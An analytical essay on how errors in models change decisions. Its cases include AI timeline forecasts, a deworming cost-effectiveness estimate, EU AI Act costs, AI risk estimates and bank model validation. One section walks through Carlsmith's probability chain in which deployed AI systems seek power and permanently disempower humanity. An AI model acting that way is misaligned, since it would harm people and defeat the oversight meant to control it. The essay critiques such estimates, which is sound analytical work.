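|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run growth rates, with the ceiling | 2053 |
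| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, with the ceiling | 2053 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, no ceiling | 2036 |
| Physical compute also grows 3.6 times a year, with the ceiling | 2036 |
| Physical compute also grows 3.6 times a year, no ceiling | 2032 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the 2053 date, because algorithms reach their ceiling, a 1,000-fold improvement, long before then at either rate. Physical compute still has to cover the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 33 years at Cotra's rate. This calculation leaves out the spending burst before 2025, the limit on spending and the other anchors. With a smaller compute requirement, faster algorithms would bring the date forward even with the ceiling. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, they have reached the ceiling by about now, so the ceiling was probably as wrong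 as the rate.

These were model errors, and they were decisive for anyone who used the median to choose between projects that produce results within ten years and projects that take thirty.

### Why the sensitivity tools did not prevent the miss

Cotra made her inputs unusually easy to test. She published the model's code, and an online tool let readers enter their own values and see other people's. In her announcement, she warned that the report might well contain errors and that many inputs were not well established.

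But users had to supply better values themselves, and in 2020 they had little evidence to base them on. The only other systematic study of algorithmic progress that Cotra knew of was from 2013, mostly before the rise of deep learning. Anyone who changed one input at a time would also have missed the problem because of the ceiling, much as the flaws in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper look minor when examined one by one.

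Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra's model used single values instead of ranges for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute. The spread of dates therefore came mainly from uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI would require. Her roughly 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 included almost no allowance for growth being faster than she expected.

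The compute requirement depends on the length of the training horizon, which could vary by a factor of a billion. Cotra called this length her largest source of uncertainty. But Alexander reports that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast dates.

Some readers rightly questioned Cotra's algorithmic forecast. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things and based that forecast on one paper about image classifiers, though his main objection was that she relied on chips continuing to get cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, praised the framework in a comment on Cotra's announcement, but thought her estimate of the compute required was too high and that the requirement might fall faster than she projected.

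### Competing explanations of the miss

Alexander thinks Cotra built a sound model but got one important input badly wrong. AI improved mainly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, as her framework assumed, and companies built the giant data centres. But his evidence that the corrected model works is its agreement with other recent forecasts. This is weak support, because some of those forecasters use the same framework or were influenced by it.

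Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the method itself was wrong. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, so estimating the brain's computation in several ways and averaging the results doesn't help. In April 2020, the economist David Roodman also objected mainly to what he called the report's ecumenical approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*).

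Yudkowsky also expected the forecast to be too late, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less compute. So far he looks right about that. But he also thought that scaling up the GPT design would probably stop helping not far beyond GPT-3, and it kept helping. Alexander sees only one real change of method since 2020, which is that AI systems from 2024 onwards do more computation before answering. He doubts that this matters much over 12 orders of magnitude.

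Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argued that it gives a soft upper limit on the arrival date, because once a project can afford the brute-force route, somebody will take either that route or a cheaper one. An early arrival therefore wouldn't refute the estimate. This is a fair reading of the argument, but it doesn't justify the headline date. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra says the most reasonable interpretation is a rough central estimate, neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive.

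A less charitable explanation is that the choice of inputs was biased towards a respectable answer. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI forecasts tend to give dates about 30 years away, and joked that algorithmic progress was one of the "tunable underdetermined parameters" that got Cotra to that figure. Karnofsky conceded that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to make their timelines more conservative because of the burden of proof.

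Cotra's longer halving time fits that description, though she gave reasons for it and told readers there was massive room for judgement. But it explains less than a third of the algorithmic shortfall, and the framework didn't force anyone to choose 30 years. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who took 15 years or less from the same report. Caution probably made the error worse without being its main cause. Nobody can rule out that, with a better figure for algorithms, Cotra would have found the resulting date implausible and changed something else.

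### Disputes over how fast algorithms improve

The "observed" threefold improvement is an estimate, and researchers disagree about it more than they did in 2020. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

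Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually treat it as whatever improvement more compute doesn't account for, much as economists estimate productivity growth as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. This method counts any other source of improvement, including better training data, as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI now thinks better data might account for most of the measured progress.

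Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on what researchers hold fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 4-fold or 5-fold each year, depending on which family of Llama models it uses as a baseline. The 95% intervals run from 1-fold or 2-fold up to 10-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the smallest training run that has reached a given test score. This measures how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing system, which may be much faster than progress at the frontier.

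*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that cluster around 3× to 4× per year, and questions whether their agreement means much. If the estimates measure different things, their similarity doesn't confirm any of them.

The most serious dispute is over whether a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, as Cotra and Davidson both assumed. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two changes account for 88% of the gains it could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was the Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Both save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found the same pattern in small experiments,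 where advances of this type gave a small model no benefit or made it slightly worse.

If so, algorithmic progress partly depends on growth in physical compute. Suppose algorithms seem to improve threefold a year, but 88% of that (in logarithms) appears only because training runs keep getting bigger. If the runs stopped growing, algorithms would improve by a factor of only about 1.14 a year (3^0.12). This dependence would hardly change a forecast for 2028, because compute is still growing fast, but a forecast for the late 2030s could be years too early if spending levels off before then.

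In Davidson's takeoff model, AI that automates research can raise effective compute enormously through software alone. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that if the best algorithms need large amounts of compute, even large improvements to them won't bring arbitrarily large gains until developers have built enough computing power to use them.

### What nobody can score yet

Later data can test the growth rates in these forecasts, but not the predicted arrival dates. Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts. Transformative AI in 2052 would match her median, and she gave its arrival in 2029 a small but real chance.

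The compute requirement is also untested, and measurements of growth alone can't settle it. Suppose physical compute has grown 4-fold a year since 2020 and algorithmic efficiency has grown 60-fold a year. Effective compute would have grown 240-fold a year and covered all 12 orders of magnitude by 2025. No AI system had transformed the world by then, so either the 60-fold rate doesn't apply to frontier systems or the requirement is higher than Cotra's central estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grew only 3-fold a year, that estimate could still be right. A modeller who revises either the algorithmic growth rate or the compute requirement may therefore need to revise the other.

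Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do all economic work by the end of 2026, has failed. His central scenario, in which AI automates at least 20% of AI research tasks by the same date, is harder to judge because the result depends on which tasks people count and how they weight them.

Davidson's estimate of takeoff speed has the same problem. When he varied the inputs over many simulations, the median time from 20% automation to full automation was about 3 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. To measure that time, people would have to agree on when automation had passed 20%.

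## Errors in cost-benefit analyses and AI risk estimates

A forecast of when AI will reach some ability affects a decision only after somebody weighs it against costs and stakes. Cost-benefit analyses and risk estimates include that weighing in the calculation, so it is easier to see whether correcting an error would change the recommendation.

### A hundredfold error in a deworming estimate

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation, ranked health programmes by the cost of saving one disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), roughly a year of healthy life. It estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY, making it the second most cost-effective programme, after hygiene promotion. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind this figure and found five errors. Correcting them raises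 the cost to $326.43, according to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*.

Nearly all of the projected benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment due to roundworm. Three errors inflated it, shown here for children in Latin America:

| Error | Used | Correct | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every child at risk of the symptom as having it | 100% of those at risk | 5% | 20 times |
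| Applying a count per million children to a smaller group | 45,060 in 208,530 | 45,060 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 times |
| Swapping the severity scores of two symptoms | 0.463 | 0.024 | 19 times |

Together, these errors multiply the estimated benefit from this symptom by about 1,850. After correction, the cost per DALY rose only 96-fold because the errors had inflated the benefits from other symptoms less. The remaining two errors concerned whipworm, and one made deworming look worse than it was by giving a duration of 0.05 years for a symptom that lasts a year.

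GiveWell became suspicious because another study had put the cost at $280. A volunteer then rebuilt the estimate from references that the report's own contributors recommended, and also got a much higher cost. Obtaining the spreadsheet and working out what its inputs meant took months of correspondence with six scholars, some of whom read the same badly labelled table differently. After that, a comparison with official health statistics was enough to show that something was badly wrong:

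Multiplying 22% of 110 million children by a severity of 0.463 gives about 11.2 million DALYs lost a year. The official figure for all the harm roundworm did to these children was 31,000.

The chapter had 18 authors, including many of the world's leading specialists. GiveWell infers that nobody had examined the calculation independently, because it thinks any expert who did would have caught the errors. GiveWell's own staff missed one of the five errors at first and made substantial mistakes when they tried to add long-term effects.

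The errors were decisive for anyone who relied on the ranking. Deworming fell from second place to about the level of treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, and no longer met the World Bank's initial standard of $100 per DALY for a highly cost-effective programme. A GiveWell follow-up that allowed for long-term effects and cheaper drugs estimated costs per DALY from $77 in East Asia to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa, so whether deworming meets the standard also depends on the region.

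The errors weren't decisive for GiveWell, which still considered deworming highly promising, with a best estimate of $30 to $80. As an outside reader explained in a post for GiveWell (2013), its recommendation depended on the possibility that dewormed children earn more as adults. The Happier Lives Institute later objected in *Deworming and decay* that GiveWell's model kept this income gain constant for 40 years, which conflicts with data from the main study. If the gain shrank by a hypothetical 5% a year, the total over 40 years would equal only 17 years of the initial gain. Checking the spreadsheet's arithmetic would not reveal this problem.

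When Froolow posted a list of apparent errors in GiveWell's later models, GiveWell replied that each was either not an error or would not change its grants.

### The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20% (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*).

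The figures came from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the research institute CEPS and two partners carried out for the European Commission. The study estimated that complying with the Act's five main requirements would cost €29,277 a year for a reference AI system worth €170,000, or 17% of the system's value. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), members of the study team inferred that the Center had multiplied this 17% by the higher of two forecasts of all AI investment in the EU. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 17% of the higher forecast, €182 billion, is €30.9 billion.

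CEPS had two objections. The requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. And companies already do some of the required work, such as making sure their systems are accurate, so the Act doesn't add the full 17%. The study's yearly figures show how much each objection matters:

| Calculation for 2021–2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| Full compliance cost on all AI investment | €31.3 billion |
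| Leaving out work companies would do anyway | €24.2 billion |
| Counting only the 10% of AI assumed to be high-risk | €2.4 billion |

The total falls by a factor of 13, nearly all of it from the share of AI that the law covers. (With the lower investment forecast, it falls to €1.0 billion.)

Counting compliance costs for every AI system when the rules apply to only a few is a model error. The right share is harder to establish and, according to the study, unknown. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% figure was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the economy were exposed. The Commission replied that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. But even a 35% share would bring the total to only €8.5 billion, or €11 billion if companies had to do all the work from scratch. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller rightly said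 that the debate depends on this share, but his own 35% figure supports about a third of his headline cost.

CEPS's total could easily be too low. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought its wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and doubling it would raise the cost per system by 37%. The €2.4 billion also leaves out certification, which the study puts at about €23,000 per system. That is 13.5% of the system's value and 79% of a year's compliance costs, though the study describes it as 13.5% of the compliance costs. If every high-risk system needed outside certification, the total would roughly double. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study of German start-ups, finds that the Act's impact is broader than people often assume, which is some reason to doubt the 10% as well.

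DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, has since estimated that compliance will cost €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The study's upper figure for 2025 was €0.7 billion, and Mueller's was €10.9 billion. These figures cover only costs. The choice of estimate would change the vote of a legislator who thought the Act's benefits were worth €1 billion a year, but not the vote of one who thought they were worth €20 billion.

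### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published evidence for its plan to expand AI computing. It estimated that AI computing in the UK would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, pointed out that this implied almost carbon-free electricity. The check takes two lines:

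11.2 gigawatts of data centres running 90% of the time use about 88 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing 0.142 million tonnes by 88 billion kilowatt-hours gives about 1.6 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Even if the UK meets the government's 2030 target of 50 grams, these data centres would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times the department's highest estimate.

DSIT deleted the estimate after Gabbatiss asked about it. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) replaced it with 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, compares this ten-year total with the old figure, which covered a single year. Dividing the new upper figure by ten gives 12.3 million tonnes a year, 87 times the old one, so the headline's "100-fold" is about right. DSIT attributes the change to new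 analysis and doesn't identify a mistake, but the conclusion that emissions would be negligible no longer holds.

The corrected text seems to contain another large error. It projects that AI computing in the UK will use 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year by 2035. The UK government's *AI's thirst for water* (2025) puts AI's worldwide water use at 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027 and describes that as more than half of the UK's total water use. DSIT's lower figure would therefore be over seven times the UK's total. The most likely explanation is that someone wrote cubic metres instead of litres, which would make the figures a thousand times too large. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, a plausible rate for cooling, 88 billion kilowatt-hours would need about 0.18 trillion litres, which is within DSIT's range if the unit is litres.

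In the same months, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that reviews impact assessments, twice rejected the assessment for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) calls the first draft's benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". The board found that the second draft still left out the cost of switching to new cloud providers, and that arbitrary assumptions about market shares and prices seemed to drive its results.

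Officials then added a central estimate of €86.3 billion for moving applications between providers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) calls this figure maximalist because it assumes that 6,400 organisations move 30% of their applications. The report describes 6% as more plausible, which at the same average cost would be about €17 billion. Officials also replaced some of the estimated benefits with qualitative descriptions. The board approved the third draft in May 2026. The Commission maintains in its summary that the benefits outweigh the costs, which may be true, but outsiders will find it harder to test now that some of the benefits have no numbers.

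### Carlsmith's six steps

Official assessments can at least start from electricity use or wages. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk consist almost entirely of judgement. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, is among the best known. He broke the risk by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

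| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI with advanced abilities that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
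| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps is 5.1%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases across several steps are enough to produce a change that large. For example, raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

Reviewers of the report gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). For someone who wants strong precautions against any risk above 1%, Carlsmith's revision wouldn't change the decision, but accepting Thorstad's estimate instead of Soares's would.

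Soares also objected to the method, because people who split an event into many steps tend to give each a moderate probability, and the product then comes out low whatever the truth. When they estimate the later steps, they don't properly imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, the third and fifth steps each have a 10% chance, and if it is hard, they each have a 70% chance. Both average 40%, so the forecaster multiplies 0.4 by 0.4 and gets a 16% chance that both happen. The right answer is the average of 0.1² and 0.7², which is 25%. If the third step has happened, control is probably hard, so the fifth step should get 62.5% instead of 40%. That change alone would raise Carlsmith's total to 8%.

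The published figures don't show whether Carlsmith made this mistake, because 40% might be what he believed after taking the earlier steps into account. A long chain can also mislead in the other direction if readers treat its detail as evidence. Checking the multiplication would not reveal either mistake.

### Expert judgement in models of AI misuse

Models of AI misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, use many people's judgements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the risk from nine kinds of attack with and without AI, following the approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The modellers divided each attack into steps using a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. Experts then used AI systems' scores on cybersecurity tests to estimate the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and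 the damage.

The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The modellers also used language models to simulate experts. To combine the estimates, they ran a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the estimated ranges and multiplies these values.

The way modellers pool the estimates can decide the result. Take the earlier sketch of a $60 million safeguard, with ten attempted attacks a year and $20 billion of damage from each success. Suppose four experts estimate that AI raises the chance of success by 0.002, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.2 percentage points:

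AI adds $121 million a year (10 × 0.000605 × $20 billion) using the average of 0.0605 percentage points, but $40 million a year (10 × 0.0002 × $20 billion) using the median of 0.02 percentage points.

The safeguard is worth buying if the modeller uses the average of the experts' estimates, but not if the modeller uses the median. The average is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct. But if the fourth expert misread the question, the error will affect a recommendation based on the average. Language models are a doubtful remedy, because several may make the same mistake, as they did when pricing the wall.

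There is no known published comparison of the nine models' results with records of real attacks. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to make one possible, but victims often don't report them or can't tell whether the attacker used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. A single campaign like this can be used to roughly check the chance of success per target, but not the number of attackers who went unnoticed.

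Estimates for biological weapons are even harder to check. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, an AI system from April 2025 had already done so.

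So the experts were wrong by years about the part that somebody could measure. The jump in risk from 0.3% to 1.5% a year remains untested, and even ten years without such an epidemic would barely favour the lower figure. The chance of that happening is 86% if the true risk is 1.5% a year, and 97% if it is 0.3%.

### Jones on how much risk to accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can use AI to raise consumption by 10% a year. Each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, and the society can stop at any time. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

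In the first year, the gain is worth 10% of consumption. The expected loss is 6%, because there is a 1% chance of extinction and life is worth six times consumption, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. In the simplest version, where each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last, the multiple rises by 0.1 a year and reaches ten after 40 years. The loss then equals the gain, and society should stop. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three.

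Changing only the yearly risk gives very different advice:

| Yearly risk of extinction | How long to run AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 10% |
| 2% | Never start | 0% |

The recommendation reverses at a risk of 10% ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7%, so a government would need to know whether the risk is above or below that level. Experts on AI risk disagree by far more than the difference between 1% and 2%, which means the government can't use the model to decide whether to proceed.

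The result depends as much on how people value extra consumption as on the facts. If each doubling of consumption is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years instead of 40 at a yearly risk of 1%. Economists have some evidence about how people value extra income, but little of it concerns people 50 times richer than people are today.

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on prevention is justified under most of the assumptions he tries, even if he gives no weight to future generations. Jones notes that US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

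The weakest input is the estimate of how much risk the spending would remove. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,600, which is worthwhile if it removes more than 8.6% of a 1% risk of extinction. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would therefore justify the cost, but cutting it to 0.95% would not. No one has measured the effect of safety spending on extinction risk nearly precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

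### Thorstad's three mistakes

Other calculations get much larger benefits by counting everyone who might live in the future. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that such calculations share three mistakes.

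One error is to confuse the risk over all time with the risk in a particular period. Preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't ensure that humanity survives for a billion years, because it must also survive the other ten million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, it would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. People who think AI is dangerous usually put this century's risk thousands of times higher.

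The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers that remain after the intervention. If the risk is r in every century, surviving this one brings an expected 1/r centuries, counting this one. If r is 20%, that is five centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% therefore adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 expected centuries of human life, a large benefit but not an astronomical one. The higher r is, the shorter the expected future, so pessimism about later centuries weakens this argument for prevention.

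Thorstad's third objection is that these calculations assume the population will grow to fill the available space. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and demographers expect the population to peak this century. If the population settled at a tenth of the assumed size, the benefit would be a tenth as large.

The usual reply is that this is an unusually dangerous time for humanity. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one, survivors can expect about 1,000 more centuries, and the same one-point cut is worth ten centuries instead of 0.05. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a drop. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the drop doesn't have to be likely. With a 10% chance of the safe future and a 90% chance of constant danger, the cut is worth 0.01 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5) ≈ 1 century, about 20 times Thorstad's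 figure. The formula for discounting a flawed argument uses the same reasoning, since most of the value here comes from the possibility that the pessimistic model is wrong.

Thorstad is right that anyone who multiplies a small reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ lives needs to account for what happens in later centuries. Leaving those centuries out is a model error, and it is decisive for someone choosing between AI safety and, say, malaria nets purely on the number of future lives. The error doesn't affect Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP, because that case counts only people alive now.

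### Disputes that no audit can settle

Discounting gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones, and the choice of rate can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million today and prevents £100 million of damage in 30 years. At the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year, the benefit is worth £100 million ÷ 1.035³⁰ ≈ £36 million today, which is less than the safeguard costs. At 1%, it is worth £74 million, which is more. The effect grows over longer periods. At a constant 3.5%, an endless series of equal yearly benefits is worth about 29 times the first year's benefit, so nearly all of Bostrom's billion years add almost nothing to the total.

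Evidence can inform parts of the discount rate. The Treasury builds its 3.5% from 2% for expected growth in incomes, 1% for the chance of a catastrophe or other upheaval, and 0.5% for impatience. A forecaster who expects AI to raise growth to 10% a year should replace the 2% with 10%, which gives a rate of 11.5%. Data may eventually show whether the growth forecast was right, but not whether people ought to care less about a harm because it comes later.

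One cell in the deworming spreadsheet involved both a factual error and a value judgement. Its severity score of 0.463 was wrong because the scores for two symptoms were swapped, as a contributor to the original tables confirmed. Whether 0.024 is a fair score for a lasting loss of five to ten IQ points is partly a judgement about what makes a life go well, so checking the source cannot settle it.

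An auditor can still narrow such disputes by confirming that the analyst applied one rate throughout and finding the rate's switching value. For the £50 million safeguard, that value is 2.3%, so rates of 1% and 2% lead to the same decision.

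## Independent validation in banks, project finance and government

As far as GiveWell could tell, nobody had independently checked the deworming estimate, which was off by a factor of about a hundred. Banks, lenders and governments try to prevent such errors with independent validation, which means having a model examined by competent people who didn't build it and don't depend on its result. They differ in who checks the model and who can stop people from using a bad one.

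| Practice | Who checks | When | Who can block use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model validation | A separate team, usually inside the bank | Before first use, then periodically | The bank's managers or approval committee |
| Project finance model audit | An outside firm | Before the lenders release money | The lenders |
| UK government quality assurance | Other analysts, sometimes outsiders | Before a decision | The senior official in charge |
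| Scientific model comparison | Rival research groups | Every few years | Nobody |

### What American regulators asked of banks

US bank regulators issued the best-known rules in 2011, in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn inputs into numerical estimates, including methods whose inputs are expert judgement.

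Validation had three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators studied the model's design, documentation and evidence, and checked whether the modeller's choices agreed with published research and good practice. Ongoing monitoring meant checking that the bank had implemented the model properly, that staff still used it for its original purpose, and that market changes hadn't made it obsolete. Outcomes analysis compared the model's output with what happened, including backtests on periods the modeller hadn't used to build it.

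Outcomes analysis works much better for common events than for rare ones. With invented numbers:

A model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default in a year. If defaults are independent, chance alone moves the total by about 14 in a typical year. A total of 300 therefore means the model is wrong or something, such as a recession, has hit many borrowers at once.

Ten years of records barely test a model's estimate of a loss expected once in a hundred years, just as ten years without a major epidemic would barely test the experts' estimates of that risk. The regulators told banks that, when data are lacking, they should inform senior managers of the model's limits and consider restricting its use, adjusting its output or relying on other models.

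The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person critically reviewed that work.

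Banks also had to review each model at least once a year and keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. An inventory gives the denominator for an error rate, but no bank is known to have published one.

### The rules in force in late 2026

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a handbook that examiners used and guidance on credit-scoring models dating from 1997. The new version keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but it is looser in several ways:

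| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, according to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and generative or agentic AI |
| Repeat checks | At least yearly | As often as the model's purpose and risk require |
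| Independence | Usually separate staff with no stake | Enough independence to stay objective, however the bank organises it |

Under SR 26-2, validation usually comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model first and set limits on it until it is validated. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but KPMG (2026) explains that they can when poor model management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. KPMG also says the agencies plan to request information about AI models.

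The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, so banks don't have to formally validate every budget. But the deworming estimate was little more than a chain of multiplications, so a similar calculation in a bank would probably be excluded too. Banks can still check such calculations, and the agencies expect them to decide what controls to apply to tools the guidance doesn't cover.

Britain has kept stricter expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and its rulebook still listed the statement on 11 November 2026. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models. (Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses.)

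These banks must show that validators and developers report to different managers. Validators also need access to the board, so that they can raise concerns without going through the people who want the model. Every model gets an independent review, and the riskiest models get the most thorough reviews. Reviewers look at the theory, the data and any judgements. Separate checks cover the code and any tools that staff have built themselves, such as spreadsheets. The documentation must let an outside expert reproduce the results.

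Bank staff often adjust a model's output because they think the model has missed something. The Authority expects them to show decision-makers the result with and without the adjustment, and to have someone independent review the adjustment. If they keep making the same adjustment, the bank should consider whether the model's design is at fault.

An amendment in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarifies that a bank doesn't have to meet these expectations to get its internal models approved. But since 16 April 2026, banks with approved models have also had to assess their stress-test models against the expectations, according to the Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026).

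### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bets were so large that rival traders called the man behind them the London Whale. His office invested deposits that the bank didn't need for lending. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the loss, described it in a letter to regulators, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013). The portfolio's face value tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

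SR 11-7 was already in force when the bank's internal Model Review Group approved a new model of the office's value at risk (VaR) in January 2012. VaR is the most a portfolio should lose in a day, with 95% or 99% confidence. The new model roughly halved the reported VaR.

After the loss, the group looked again and found several errors. The New Statesman quotes the bank's own report on the worst of them. To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110:

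> Intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%
>
> Actual: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement it measured this way. The bank's investigators thought this had lowered the VaR, but couldn't tell by how much, because they didn't know whether the error affected every instrument or when it had entered the spreadsheet. The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, and the reviewers may have approved a version without it.

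The reviewers did know that the process was prone to such mistakes. According to *The Importance of Excel* (2013), staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. The reviewers noticed this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process and fix another significant flaw. Nobody made sure that the automation happened.

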